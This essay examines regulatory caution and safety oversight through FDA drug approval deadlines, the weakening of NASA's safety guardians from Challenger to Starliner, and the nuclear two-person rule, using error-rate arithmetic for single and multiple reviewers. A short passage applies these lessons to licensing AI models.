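But blame alone can't explain the 2.5 per cent standard. An official who insists on it acts as if harm from approving a bad drug mattered nearly 50 times as much as equal harm from rejecting a good one in the pancreatic cancer trial, but only about a quarter as much in the prostate cancer trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional error rates to other industries, particularly manufacturing, so some of the apparent caution may be habit.

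### What deadlines did to the reviews

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA by letting it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for accepting deadlines. After a revision in 1997, the deadlines were ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency promised to meet the deadlines for 90 per cent of drugs, though the law did not require it to.

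Congress left the decision to a cautious FDA but limited how long the agency could take. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the consequences in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using the approval times of new drugs since 1950. After the law passed, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of receiving a boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one version of the drug.

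Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. A few months later, FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the journal, saying that its data contained errors and their own analysis did not support its conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues stood by the finding. In 2012 Carpenter published a fuller study with different co-authors, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

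Besides haste, another possible explanation is that the applications still undecided near a deadline are often the difficult ones, which might have caused more trouble anyway. A deadline also doesn't force the FDA to approve a drug, because the agency can meet it by declining for the time being. But the 2012 study found signs in the records of advisory committees that deadlines shortened the last stage of deliberation, which suggests that haste did some of the harm. If so, the deadlines had the same fault as the 2.5 per cent standard. They sped up easy and hard cases alike, although the FDA's caution was useful mainly in the hard ones.

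### Who decides in late 2026

The law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs. The secretary delegates it to the FDA's commissioner, who delegates most of it to career officials. Politicians therefore have formal authority, but reviewers have most of the real authority. A health secretary first publicly overruled the FDA in 2011, over nonprescription sales of an emergency contraceptive to young teenagers.

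That division has weakened since 2025. That June, Marty Makary, then commissioner, announced vouchers that promise a decision in as little as one to two months for products in the "national interest". *FDA turmoil* (2026), a Newsday opinion article by the former FDA official Michael Blum and the law professor Edward Rubin, sets out the critics' case that political appointees choose who gets a voucher, that no published criteria bind them, and that approval moves from established experts to mixed teams that may know less about the drug. The FDA replies that existing health laws allow the program, and companies that received vouchers have praised it.

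Many of the FDA's critics wanted faster approval, and Isakov and colleagues' results support taking more risk for a disease like pancreatic cancer. But "national interest" is a different test from the severity of a disease, and Makary suggested that a drug's price might count towards it. The FDA's leaders have also not always been bolder than their staff. They overrode clinical reviewers to restrict COVID-19 vaccines for children and for adults under 65, and according to Blum and Rubin they did so without new data. The agency's caution now seems to depend more on its leaders' views.

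Those leaders keep changing. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the acting commissioner who replaced him, Kyle Diamantas, soon reversed some of Makary's policies, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists. The White House nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent job in August but withdrew the nomination in November when support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton*, 2026). Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). His successor, Sara Brenner, is also only acting, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

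Career staff still review applications, and the centres for drugs and for biologics, such as vaccines and gene therapies, have had permanent directors again since September. But the agency lost many experienced people to layoffs and early retirements in 2025, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) found it still short-staffed in November. Carpenter's mechanism works only if officials expect to be around when a bad drug comes to light, or care about the agency's reputation after they leave. An acting commissioner with a few months in office has less reason to worry about either. It will take years to find out whether the drugs approved in this period are less safe.

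The FDA can also consult advisory committees of outside experts, whose public votes don't bind it. In July 2026 one committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments. It did so despite a lack of substantive evidence, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Blum and Rubin note that the FDA had added peptide producers to the committee as voting members, and agency staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before.

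In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new advisory committee members, including consumer representatives. These representatives may be less independent than they sound. Millman (2026) reports in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* that existing patient and consumer members often have ties to groups funded by drug companies. A committee makes the FDA more credible only if outsiders believe the agency didn't choose the members for how they would vote.

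### What carries over to other dangerous technologies

A government office that licensed AI models would probably become cautious for the same reasons as the FDA. People would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved, but few would notice the discoveries that a delayed model might have led to. An AI company that judges its own models is in nearly the opposite position, because delay hurts the company itself, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

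A mistaken approval can be harder to correct for an AI model than for a drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then, but the withdrawal prevented further harm. A company can likewise switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or a weapon design that someone has obtained from a model.

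Drug regulators also make many similar decisions and can count the results, which is how Carpenter could test the effect of deadlines. Nobody has comparable records for advanced AI models, and tests of those models are less informative than a large clinical trial. Suppose approving a bad product does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. With a trial as informative as the one for prostate cancer, the formula for the best bar gives one that 87 per cent of good products still pass. With a test on which good products score only one standard error better than bad ones, only about 1 in 50,000 good products pass. If rejecting a good product does 100 times as much harm as approving a bad one, nearly every bad product passes the same weak test. When tests are that poor, the decision depends almost entirely on how the decision-maker weighs the two errors.

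## Spaceflight safety at NASA: how independent guardians weaken

NASA has lost three crews in its spacecraft, and each loss led to a new guardian of safety. After a launch-pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, mostly of outside experts. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, and after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, it set up a separate technical authority. Official investigators have examined these bodies repeatedly over forty years, so NASA is a good test of whether a safety guardian lasts.

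### From Challenger to Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints, stiffened by the cold, would not seal. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

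According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference between Marshall Space Flight Center and the contractor Thiokol on the eve of the launch, and no safety representative sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the quality office answered to the director who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware.

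These arrangements had got worse after 1982, when NASA declared the shuttle "operational". Safety staff at Marshall shrank as the number of flights grew, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. A panel on crew safety had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that took over neither its members nor its work. Nobody seems to have decided that the shuttle should do without a central body for flight safety. This is drift, in which a guardian's standards or powers gradually weaken without anyone deciding that they should.

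NASA responded to the commission by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers decided not to get them. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle broke up on its way home, again killing all seven crew members.

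The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA but found "vestiges" of one. The headquarters safety office wrote policy, but much of the safety staff at NASA's centers depended on the Shuttle program for funding. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and raised no objection. NASA's own review also found that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

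### The technical authority and its revision

A program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and safety, and the board thought safety would keep losing out to cost and schedule. It wanted a separate authority to control the technical standards. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flight International. In the text that Spaceflight Now published, only the new authority could waive a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

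NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, with its own budget, to investigate technical problems for any program. It also gave its chief engineer the new independent technical authority. The chief engineer delegated this authority to "warrant holders", specialists who each controlled the standards for a particular system or discipline.

The warrants lasted little more than a year. Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, and by 2006 NASA had moved the authority into the engineering organisations at its centers, under the center directors. NASA's leaders thought the separate warrants confused the lines of responsibility and kept the authority too far from the engineers who knew the hardware. NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. The programs they check do not fund them, and a program manager needs their agreement to accept a safety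 risk. Disputes move up the hierarchy, if necessary to the administrator.

The board had wanted something close to a veto, but NASA ended up with a protected right of appeal. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have taken refuge on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. Still, unlike in 1986, two senior officials objected openly, and Griffin knew their reasons when he accepted the risk.

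### How a guardian weakens

Economists who study regulatory capture usually begin with money and careers. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, and they can offer politicians votes and money.

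Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in their 1991 paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In the model, an agency sometimes finds evidence that a firm would like to hide. The agency can suppress the evidence but can't forge it, and Congress sees only what the agency reports. Congress must therefore offer the agency a reward for reporting the evidence that is worth at least as much as the firm's favours for hiding it.

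Suppose an inspector's report of a fault would cost a contractor 10. The contractor can offer the inspector favours, such as a future job, but each favour costs the contractor twice what it is worth to the inspector. The most it can offer is worth 5 to the inspector, so the government has to reward an honest report with more than 5. If the government instead shares the cost of delays, so that a report costs the contractor only 4, a reward just above 2 is enough, but the contractor has less reason to avoid delays. Laffont and Tirole found more generally that the threat of capture is a reason to give firms weaker financial incentives.

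NASA's guardians depended more on the program itself than on a company. A safety engineer paid from the shuttle budget knows that a long delay is unwelcome, and can be influenced by that without being bribed and perhaps without noticing. The cuts of the 1990s, which Warwick reports reduced the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent, made this worse.

A guardian also weakens if it relies on others for information, as the FAA did with MCAS. Until 1983, centers such as Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle program office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. That year, a revision from Johnson's director of safety removed safety problems and trends from the requirement. The director later explained the change as streamlining. The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem reports in 1984 and 1985 went to the program's managers.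 One copy reached Johnson, addressed to an engineer in flight control.

People who work together for years also come to see risks in the same way. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that regulators absorb an industry's view because they identify with its people, respect their status or know them socially. This can happen without any payment, and a separate budget may not prevent it. Johnson's safety director probably believed that an operational shuttle needed less paperwork, since nearly everyone else in the program believed it.

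In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of anomalies the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not allow for, study it, and conclude that the safety margin is still adequate. After the shuttle returns safely, the anomaly seems normal, and the next, slightly worse one looks like a small step. In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's procedures throughout and were not knowingly gambling.

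The O-rings fit this pattern. Hot gas damaged or leaked past the rings in the boosters' field joints (those assembled at the launch site) on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Nobody had plotted this trend, though Marshall's quality director said afterwards that it was obvious once the data were assembled. After one flight in 1985, engineers found 0.171 inches of erosion on the main ring of a nozzle joint, where they had expected at most 0.070. Marshall formally barred further launches until it resolved the problem, but told nobody outside the center and then waived the bar for every flight.

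Safe returns are weak evidence that a risk is small. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should therefore have given the engineers' figure a 44 per cent chance of being right after the twenty-fourth.

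People seem to learn much more than that from a lucky escape. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in 2008 by asking students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned mission. The manager's decisions were the same in each version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

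In Columbia's case the anomaly was foam, which had struck shuttles on most of the flights for which NASA had good pictures. In October 2002 a large piece from the fuel tank hit a booster, and managers did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly. Columbia launched just over three months later and was hit by foam from the same part of the tank. This is why the board wanted someone outside the program to decide what counted as an anomaly.

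### When is it capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, whose work on the FDA appears above, and the historian David Moss objected to calling a guardian captured just because a disaster happened under its oversight. They ask anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A bad outcome establishes none of these, since an honest guardian can be unlucky, ignorant or short of staff.

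By this standard, Challenger is poor evidence of capture. In the summer of 1985, the head of NASA's spaceflight office heard that a higher test pressure would cure the O-ring erosion. But engineers had used that pressure in four nozzle joints, all four had eroded, and the pressure was a likely cause of the damage. The commission concluded that this official "was not being intentionally deceived" but was obviously misled. The long decline of the safety offices looks like drift. A government can also change a guardian's remit openly, as Britain and the United States did with their AI safety institutes in 2025, which is neither capture nor drift. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a ban on industry jobs would not have helped a quality office that never plotted its own data.

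### Starliner and the Orion heat shield

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station at fixed prices, in spacecraft the companies own. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. Thrusters had also failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining why they overheated.

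The crew reached the station after four of the thrusters recovered, and NASA had to decide how to bring them home. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) lists the organisations in the final review on 24 August, including the commercial crew program, all three technical authorities and the Engineering and Safety Center. All of them wanted Starliner to return without a crew. The administrator, Bill Nelson, made the final decision, according to NASASpaceflight's *Boeing Starliner returning without crew* (2024). In its announcement, NASA gave "lack of expert concurrence" as one reason, so disagreement among the experts favoured caution. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, leaving a single backup for one axis of control.

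The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised all this. Panel members had watched the reviews and concluded that NASA "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe". But a separate investigation team interviewed 66 people, some of whom thought they had to prove the capsule unsafe before anyone would rule it out. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes one who said that opposing the optimists in the program and at Boeing felt like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA had said in September 2024 that there was no schedule pressure, yet technical teams told the investigators that they lacked time to evaluate the data.

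Both accounts may be partly right, since the worst meetings took place early in the mission and the panel mostly describes how it ended. But the dissenters won in favourable conditions. SpaceX could bring the crew home, and the test had already met the objectives that needed people on board. NASA's guardians did less well on the earlier decision to launch, which was a harder test. The Columbia board had wanted above all to take the power to grant waivers away from programs. Yet NASA waived a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew's part of the capsule, apparently without the data to justify it, and even the panel could not tell how that happened.

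NASA's safety office would have taken over responsibility for the Starliner investigation if the agency had declared a mishap soon after docking, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. The rules call for the most serious classification, Type A, when damage reaches $2 million or a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Starliner's costs exceeded that limit about a hundredfold. NASA still took 21 months to apply the label. In *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026), its Office of Inspector General blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, thought concern for the program's reputation had also played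 a part, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

The investigators traced the failure partly to NASA's "hands-off" contract and partly to a culture of accepting more risk to keep two working providers. Roberto (2026), who had studied the Columbia decisions, saw many of the same problems in the "posture of risk acceptance" that leaders of the program and Boeing conveyed to their teams. Boeing had spent $1.6 billion of its own money by August 2024, and a stake that large is the kind of incentive Laffont and Tirole warn about. But capture is unproven here too, because the public findings describe lobbying and excessive optimism, not favours, and Boeing lost the argument over the crew's return.

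NASA faced a similar question about the heat shield on Orion, the capsule for its Artemis flights to the Moon, but had no second spacecraft to use instead. When Orion returned from an uncrewed flight in December 2022, pieces of charred material had broken away from the shield. NASA investigated, and in April 2024 it appointed an independent team to review the investigation. In December 2024 it announced that the next flight, Artemis II, would carry a crew and keep its already installed heat shield, which had the same design. The capsule would take a different path through the atmosphere to reduce the damage. Replacing the shield would have meant a long delay.

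Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the damage well enough to risk a crew. In January 2026 Isaacman brought Camarda and other outsiders together with the agency's engineers to review the evidence, then confirmed the decision to fly. Camarda was not persuaded. Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026 and returned its crew safely. One safe return is only slight evidence that the decision was right, both by Carpenter and Moss's reasoning and by the arithmetic of the shuttle's 24 flights. The process was more open than in 1986 or 2003, but it was less independent than it looked, because the chair of the review team also sat on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which planned to examine the same work in 2025.

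### Remedies and what they cost

The best evidence for separate funding comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected half of a group of factories to get auditors who were assigned by lot, earned a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, funding may not account for the whole effect.

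The Columbia board's model was the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. One authority sets technical standards, another checks compliance, and a program manager may choose only among designs that the technical authority accepts. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the program. That is encouraging, but the Navy operates many similar vessels for decades, while NASA often flies something for the first time.

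Protected dissent has become routine at NASA. Anyone can raise a formal dissent, which leaders hear at the agency-level flight readiness review, as NASA (2024) explained before the Starliner decision. The Discovery launch shows that senior officials use such rights, but the Starliner interviews suggest that these rights are less useful to an engineer in an angry daily meeting with no published agenda. Roulette reported for Reuters that one official told investigators there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between teams.

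There is better evidence on rotation from banking, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Rotation exposed the states' leniency but did not end it, and each new examiner has to learn the bank again. For a spacecraft that flies only a few times, that learning could take most of the program.

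Outside panels are independent but see only part of the work. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had never examined the booster joints before Challenger, and all its members resigned in 2003 after criticism of its work before Columbia. Before Starliner's crewed flight, the panel asked NASA's leaders whether responsibility for risk was clear, and they assured the panel that it was. The panel was much more critical in its next report. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* (2026), it called the failure to declare a mishap a "diffusion of safety accountability" and concluded that the planned Artemis III landing lacked appropriate margins of safety. NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program two days later. Isaacman indicated the timing was a coincidence, so it is hard to know how much the panel's advice mattered.

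Each of these remedies moves the guardian further from the program, so the guardian knows less about it. Suppose an engineer inside a program notices 80 per cent of serious faults but reports only half of those, while an outsider notices 40 per cent and reports 90 per cent of those. The insider exposes 40 per cent of the faults and the outsider 36 per cent. If they work independently, together they expose 62 per cent, which is a good argument for having both. But if the outsider learns only what the insider passes on, the outsider exposes no additional faults.

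The commercial crew contracts kept NASA at such a distance. Isaacman said that the agency's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge to certify Starliner confidently. The inspector general found that NASA did not even use its limited rights to see Boeing's flight simulator data. The advisory panel now wants contracts to give NASA more insight into spacecraft still in development, and NASA has accepted that it must rebuild its own expertise. That will be harder because it cut about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of the total, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Of 36 major projects, 25 reported effects from the cuts. In February 2026, Isaacman announced plans to start hiring again.

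## Nuclear weapons and the requirement of two approvals

NASA's reforms mostly tried to make safety oversight more independent. Another approach is to require two people to agree, so that one person's bad judgment can't cause a disaster. The American military's two-person rule requires at least two vetted people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the rule as the most important part of procedural security.

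The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each member of a two-person team to be able to promptly recognise a wrong or unauthorised act and to step in at once to stop it.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever a legitimate authority orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, and War on the Rocks explains that the two aims are in tension. Requiring two officers to act together to launch a missile prevents one rogue officer from starting a war, but it also lets one officer who freezes block a launch that the president has ordered. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, wrote that America's nuclear commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

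A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can let lower-level commanders decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This makes it more likely that the weapons will be used when needed ("always"), but weakens the safeguard against unauthorized use ("never"). Arceneaux argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis endangers stability between nuclear states.

In the United States, two people must carry out a launch order in a missile silo, as President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes, but only one is needed to give it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president the "sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. The president may consult military advisers, who must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president does not need their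 agreement or that of Congress. Wellerstein (2020) finds that a single head of state appears to hold this power in practically every nuclear-armed country.

The two-person rule protects against a launch that the president did not order, but not against a bad order from the president. An officer may refuse a clearly illegal order, but nobody else has to approve the president's order before it goes out. The usual justification is that missiles from another continent would arrive in about half an hour, and requiring a second approver might prevent any response if nobody could reach that person.

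### Approval in series and in parallel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organisations combine the mistakes of their members, who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it. Engineers would call these arrangements series and parallel, respectively.

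Suppose each of two reviewers approves 10 per cent of unsafe proposals and rejects 15 per cent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 1 per cent of unsafe proposals get through (0.10 × 0.10), but 27.75 per cent of safe ones fail, because both reviewers approve only 72.25 per cent of them (0.85 × 0.85). If either reviewer's approval is enough, 19 per cent of unsafe proposals get through and 2.25 per cent of safe ones fail.

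| Arrangement | Unsafe proposals passed | Safe proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 15% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 1% | 27.75% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 19% | 2.25% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 2.8% | 6.1% |

The single reviewer's error rates lie exactly halfway between those of the two-reviewer arrangements. So if a second reviewer costs nothing, one of those arrangements is always at least as good as a single reviewer. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, requiring both approvals is better than requiring only one when passing an unsafe proposal does more than 12.75 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

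A majority of three reviewers passes fewer unsafe proposals and blocks fewer safe ones than a single reviewer. Requiring two approvals is better than that majority only if passing an unsafe proposal is more than about 108 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. An unauthorised nuclear launch surely meets that condition, but many other decisions don't. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best number of reviewers and level of consensus when each review also has a cost.

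A single, stricter reviewer would be cheaper than two but much less accurate. If reviewers score proposals and their errors follow a bell curve, a reviewer strict enough to pass only 1 per cent of unsafe proposals would block about half of the safe ones. The pair blocks 27.75 per cent of safe proposals, because the second reviewer adds new evidence as well as caution.

### When both reviewers make the same mistake

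The second reviewer adds less if both tend to be wrong about the same proposals. Let ρ be the correlation between their decisions on unsafe proposals. If both must approve, the share of unsafe proposals that gets through is

0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share, from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent. At 0.5 the share is 5.5 per cent, and at 1 it is 10 per cent, the same as with one reviewer. Two reviewers may agree because they read the same test report, trained in the same place or answer to the same boss, or because the second trusts the first.

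On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The displays matched only because data from a training exercise had got into the warning system the centres shared. Officers found the mistake by directly checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

The most famous case of one officer preventing a nuclear attack comes from the Cuban missile crisis, though accounts conflict. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version, reported in Peace News, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers to fire it, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

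According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the other officer, Ivan Maslennikov, had agreed, and two approvals would normally have been enough. By that account, Arkhipov had a say only because he was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be aboard, so the decisive veto depended on luck.

This version goes back to Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit. But in Orlov's recollection, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov, which sounds more like taking advice than being vetoed.

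The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a different sequence of events, based on what other submariners remembered. B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns. Savitsky believed this was an attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

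None of the submariners behind this account witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he mentioned neither an order to use the nuclear torpedo nor a refusal. He said searchlights had dazzled the captain so badly that he couldn't give orders until it was clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine.

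B-59 is a good example of approval in series if the popular version of Orlov's story is right. If the other submariners are right, Arkhipov's power to refuse mattered less than the signal he saw from the tower, which the other officer had not seen. Both men had endured the same heat and lack of news, which would have made their mistakes more alike.

### Does a second checker make the first one careless?

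Sagan doubted that adding people makes a system safer. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was rushing to put more guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks, he gave three ways this could backfire. Each new guard might secretly work for the attackers. Guards might make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act. And an organisation that feels better protected might take more risks.

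Sagan illustrates the second problem with a guard who is 75 per cent effective when working alone. Each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60 per cent effective each, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. That chance falls to 76 per cent with four guards and to zero with six.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse comes from the assumed numbers, for which no public data exist. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the total climbs to about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines only slowly. With a 5 per cent reduction, the total rises to nearly 100 per cent. Bunn also thought that guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, so more guards could make each one braver. A larger force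 also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, which limits what a single traitor can do. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how a force's size affects its performance.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, traitors among the guards made the system backfire, reduced effort made that problem worse, and overconfidence caused no backfire by itself. These results follow from Sagan's assumptions and are not evidence of how real guards behave.

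Hospitals provide some real data, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29 per cent. If the second nurse had independently caught only half of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen below 1.5. The same article cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to determine whether double-checking works.

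One likely reason for the small effect is that the second check often isn't independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that it ranges from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. Staff also skip the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads and a shortage of second nurses.

In the earlier example, one careful reviewer passes 10 per cent of unsafe proposals. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, they pass more unsafe proposals than that only if each becomes careless enough to pass more than 32 per cent. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.5, that limit falls to 17 per cent. Shared responsibility can both make reviewers less careful and correlate their mistakes, since two people who each rely on the other will tend to miss the same things. Having each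 reviewer record a judgment before seeing the other's would help with both problems.

### When doing nothing means carrying on

Everything so far assumes that nothing happens unless the reviewers approve. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares how easily political systems can change policy, based on their veto players, who must all agree to any change in the status quo. Adding veto players, or increasing the distance between their preferences, makes large changes harder in every direction.

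Suppose the speed limit on a country road is 60 miles an hour, and changing it requires the consent of both a minister who wants 50 and a parliament that wants 70. Each accepts only changes that bring the limit closer to its own ideal, so the limit stays at 60. If the limit were 30, they could agree on any increase up to 70. A third veto player who wanted 35 would rule out most of those increases by accepting nothing above 40. A third player who wanted 60 would make no difference, because that player would accept any increase the minister accepted.

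A veto therefore protects the status quo whether it is safe or dangerous. If 60 turns out to kill people, parliament can still block a reduction. Giving a cautious person a veto makes the outcome safer only where doing nothing is the safe choice.

Suppose the two reviewers must both agree to halt a project that is already running. An unsafe project then continues if either reviewer misses the danger, which happens 19 per cent of the time. This rule has the same error rates as letting either reviewer approve a project alone, even though requiring two signatures sounds strict. If either reviewer can halt the project alone, the figure falls back to 1 per cent, but 27.75 per cent of safe projects are also halted. Another solution is to let permission expire unless both reviewers renew it, so that the project ends if they do nothing.

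The default also matters for proposals to limit the president's power. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defense secretary should have to certify that any order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal. Limiting the requirement to first use makes sense because waiting is usually safer before a first strike, but during an attack it could leave the country unable to respond. However, the president can dismiss both officials, and they would probably rely on much the same intelligence as the president, so their approvals would be less independent than they appear.

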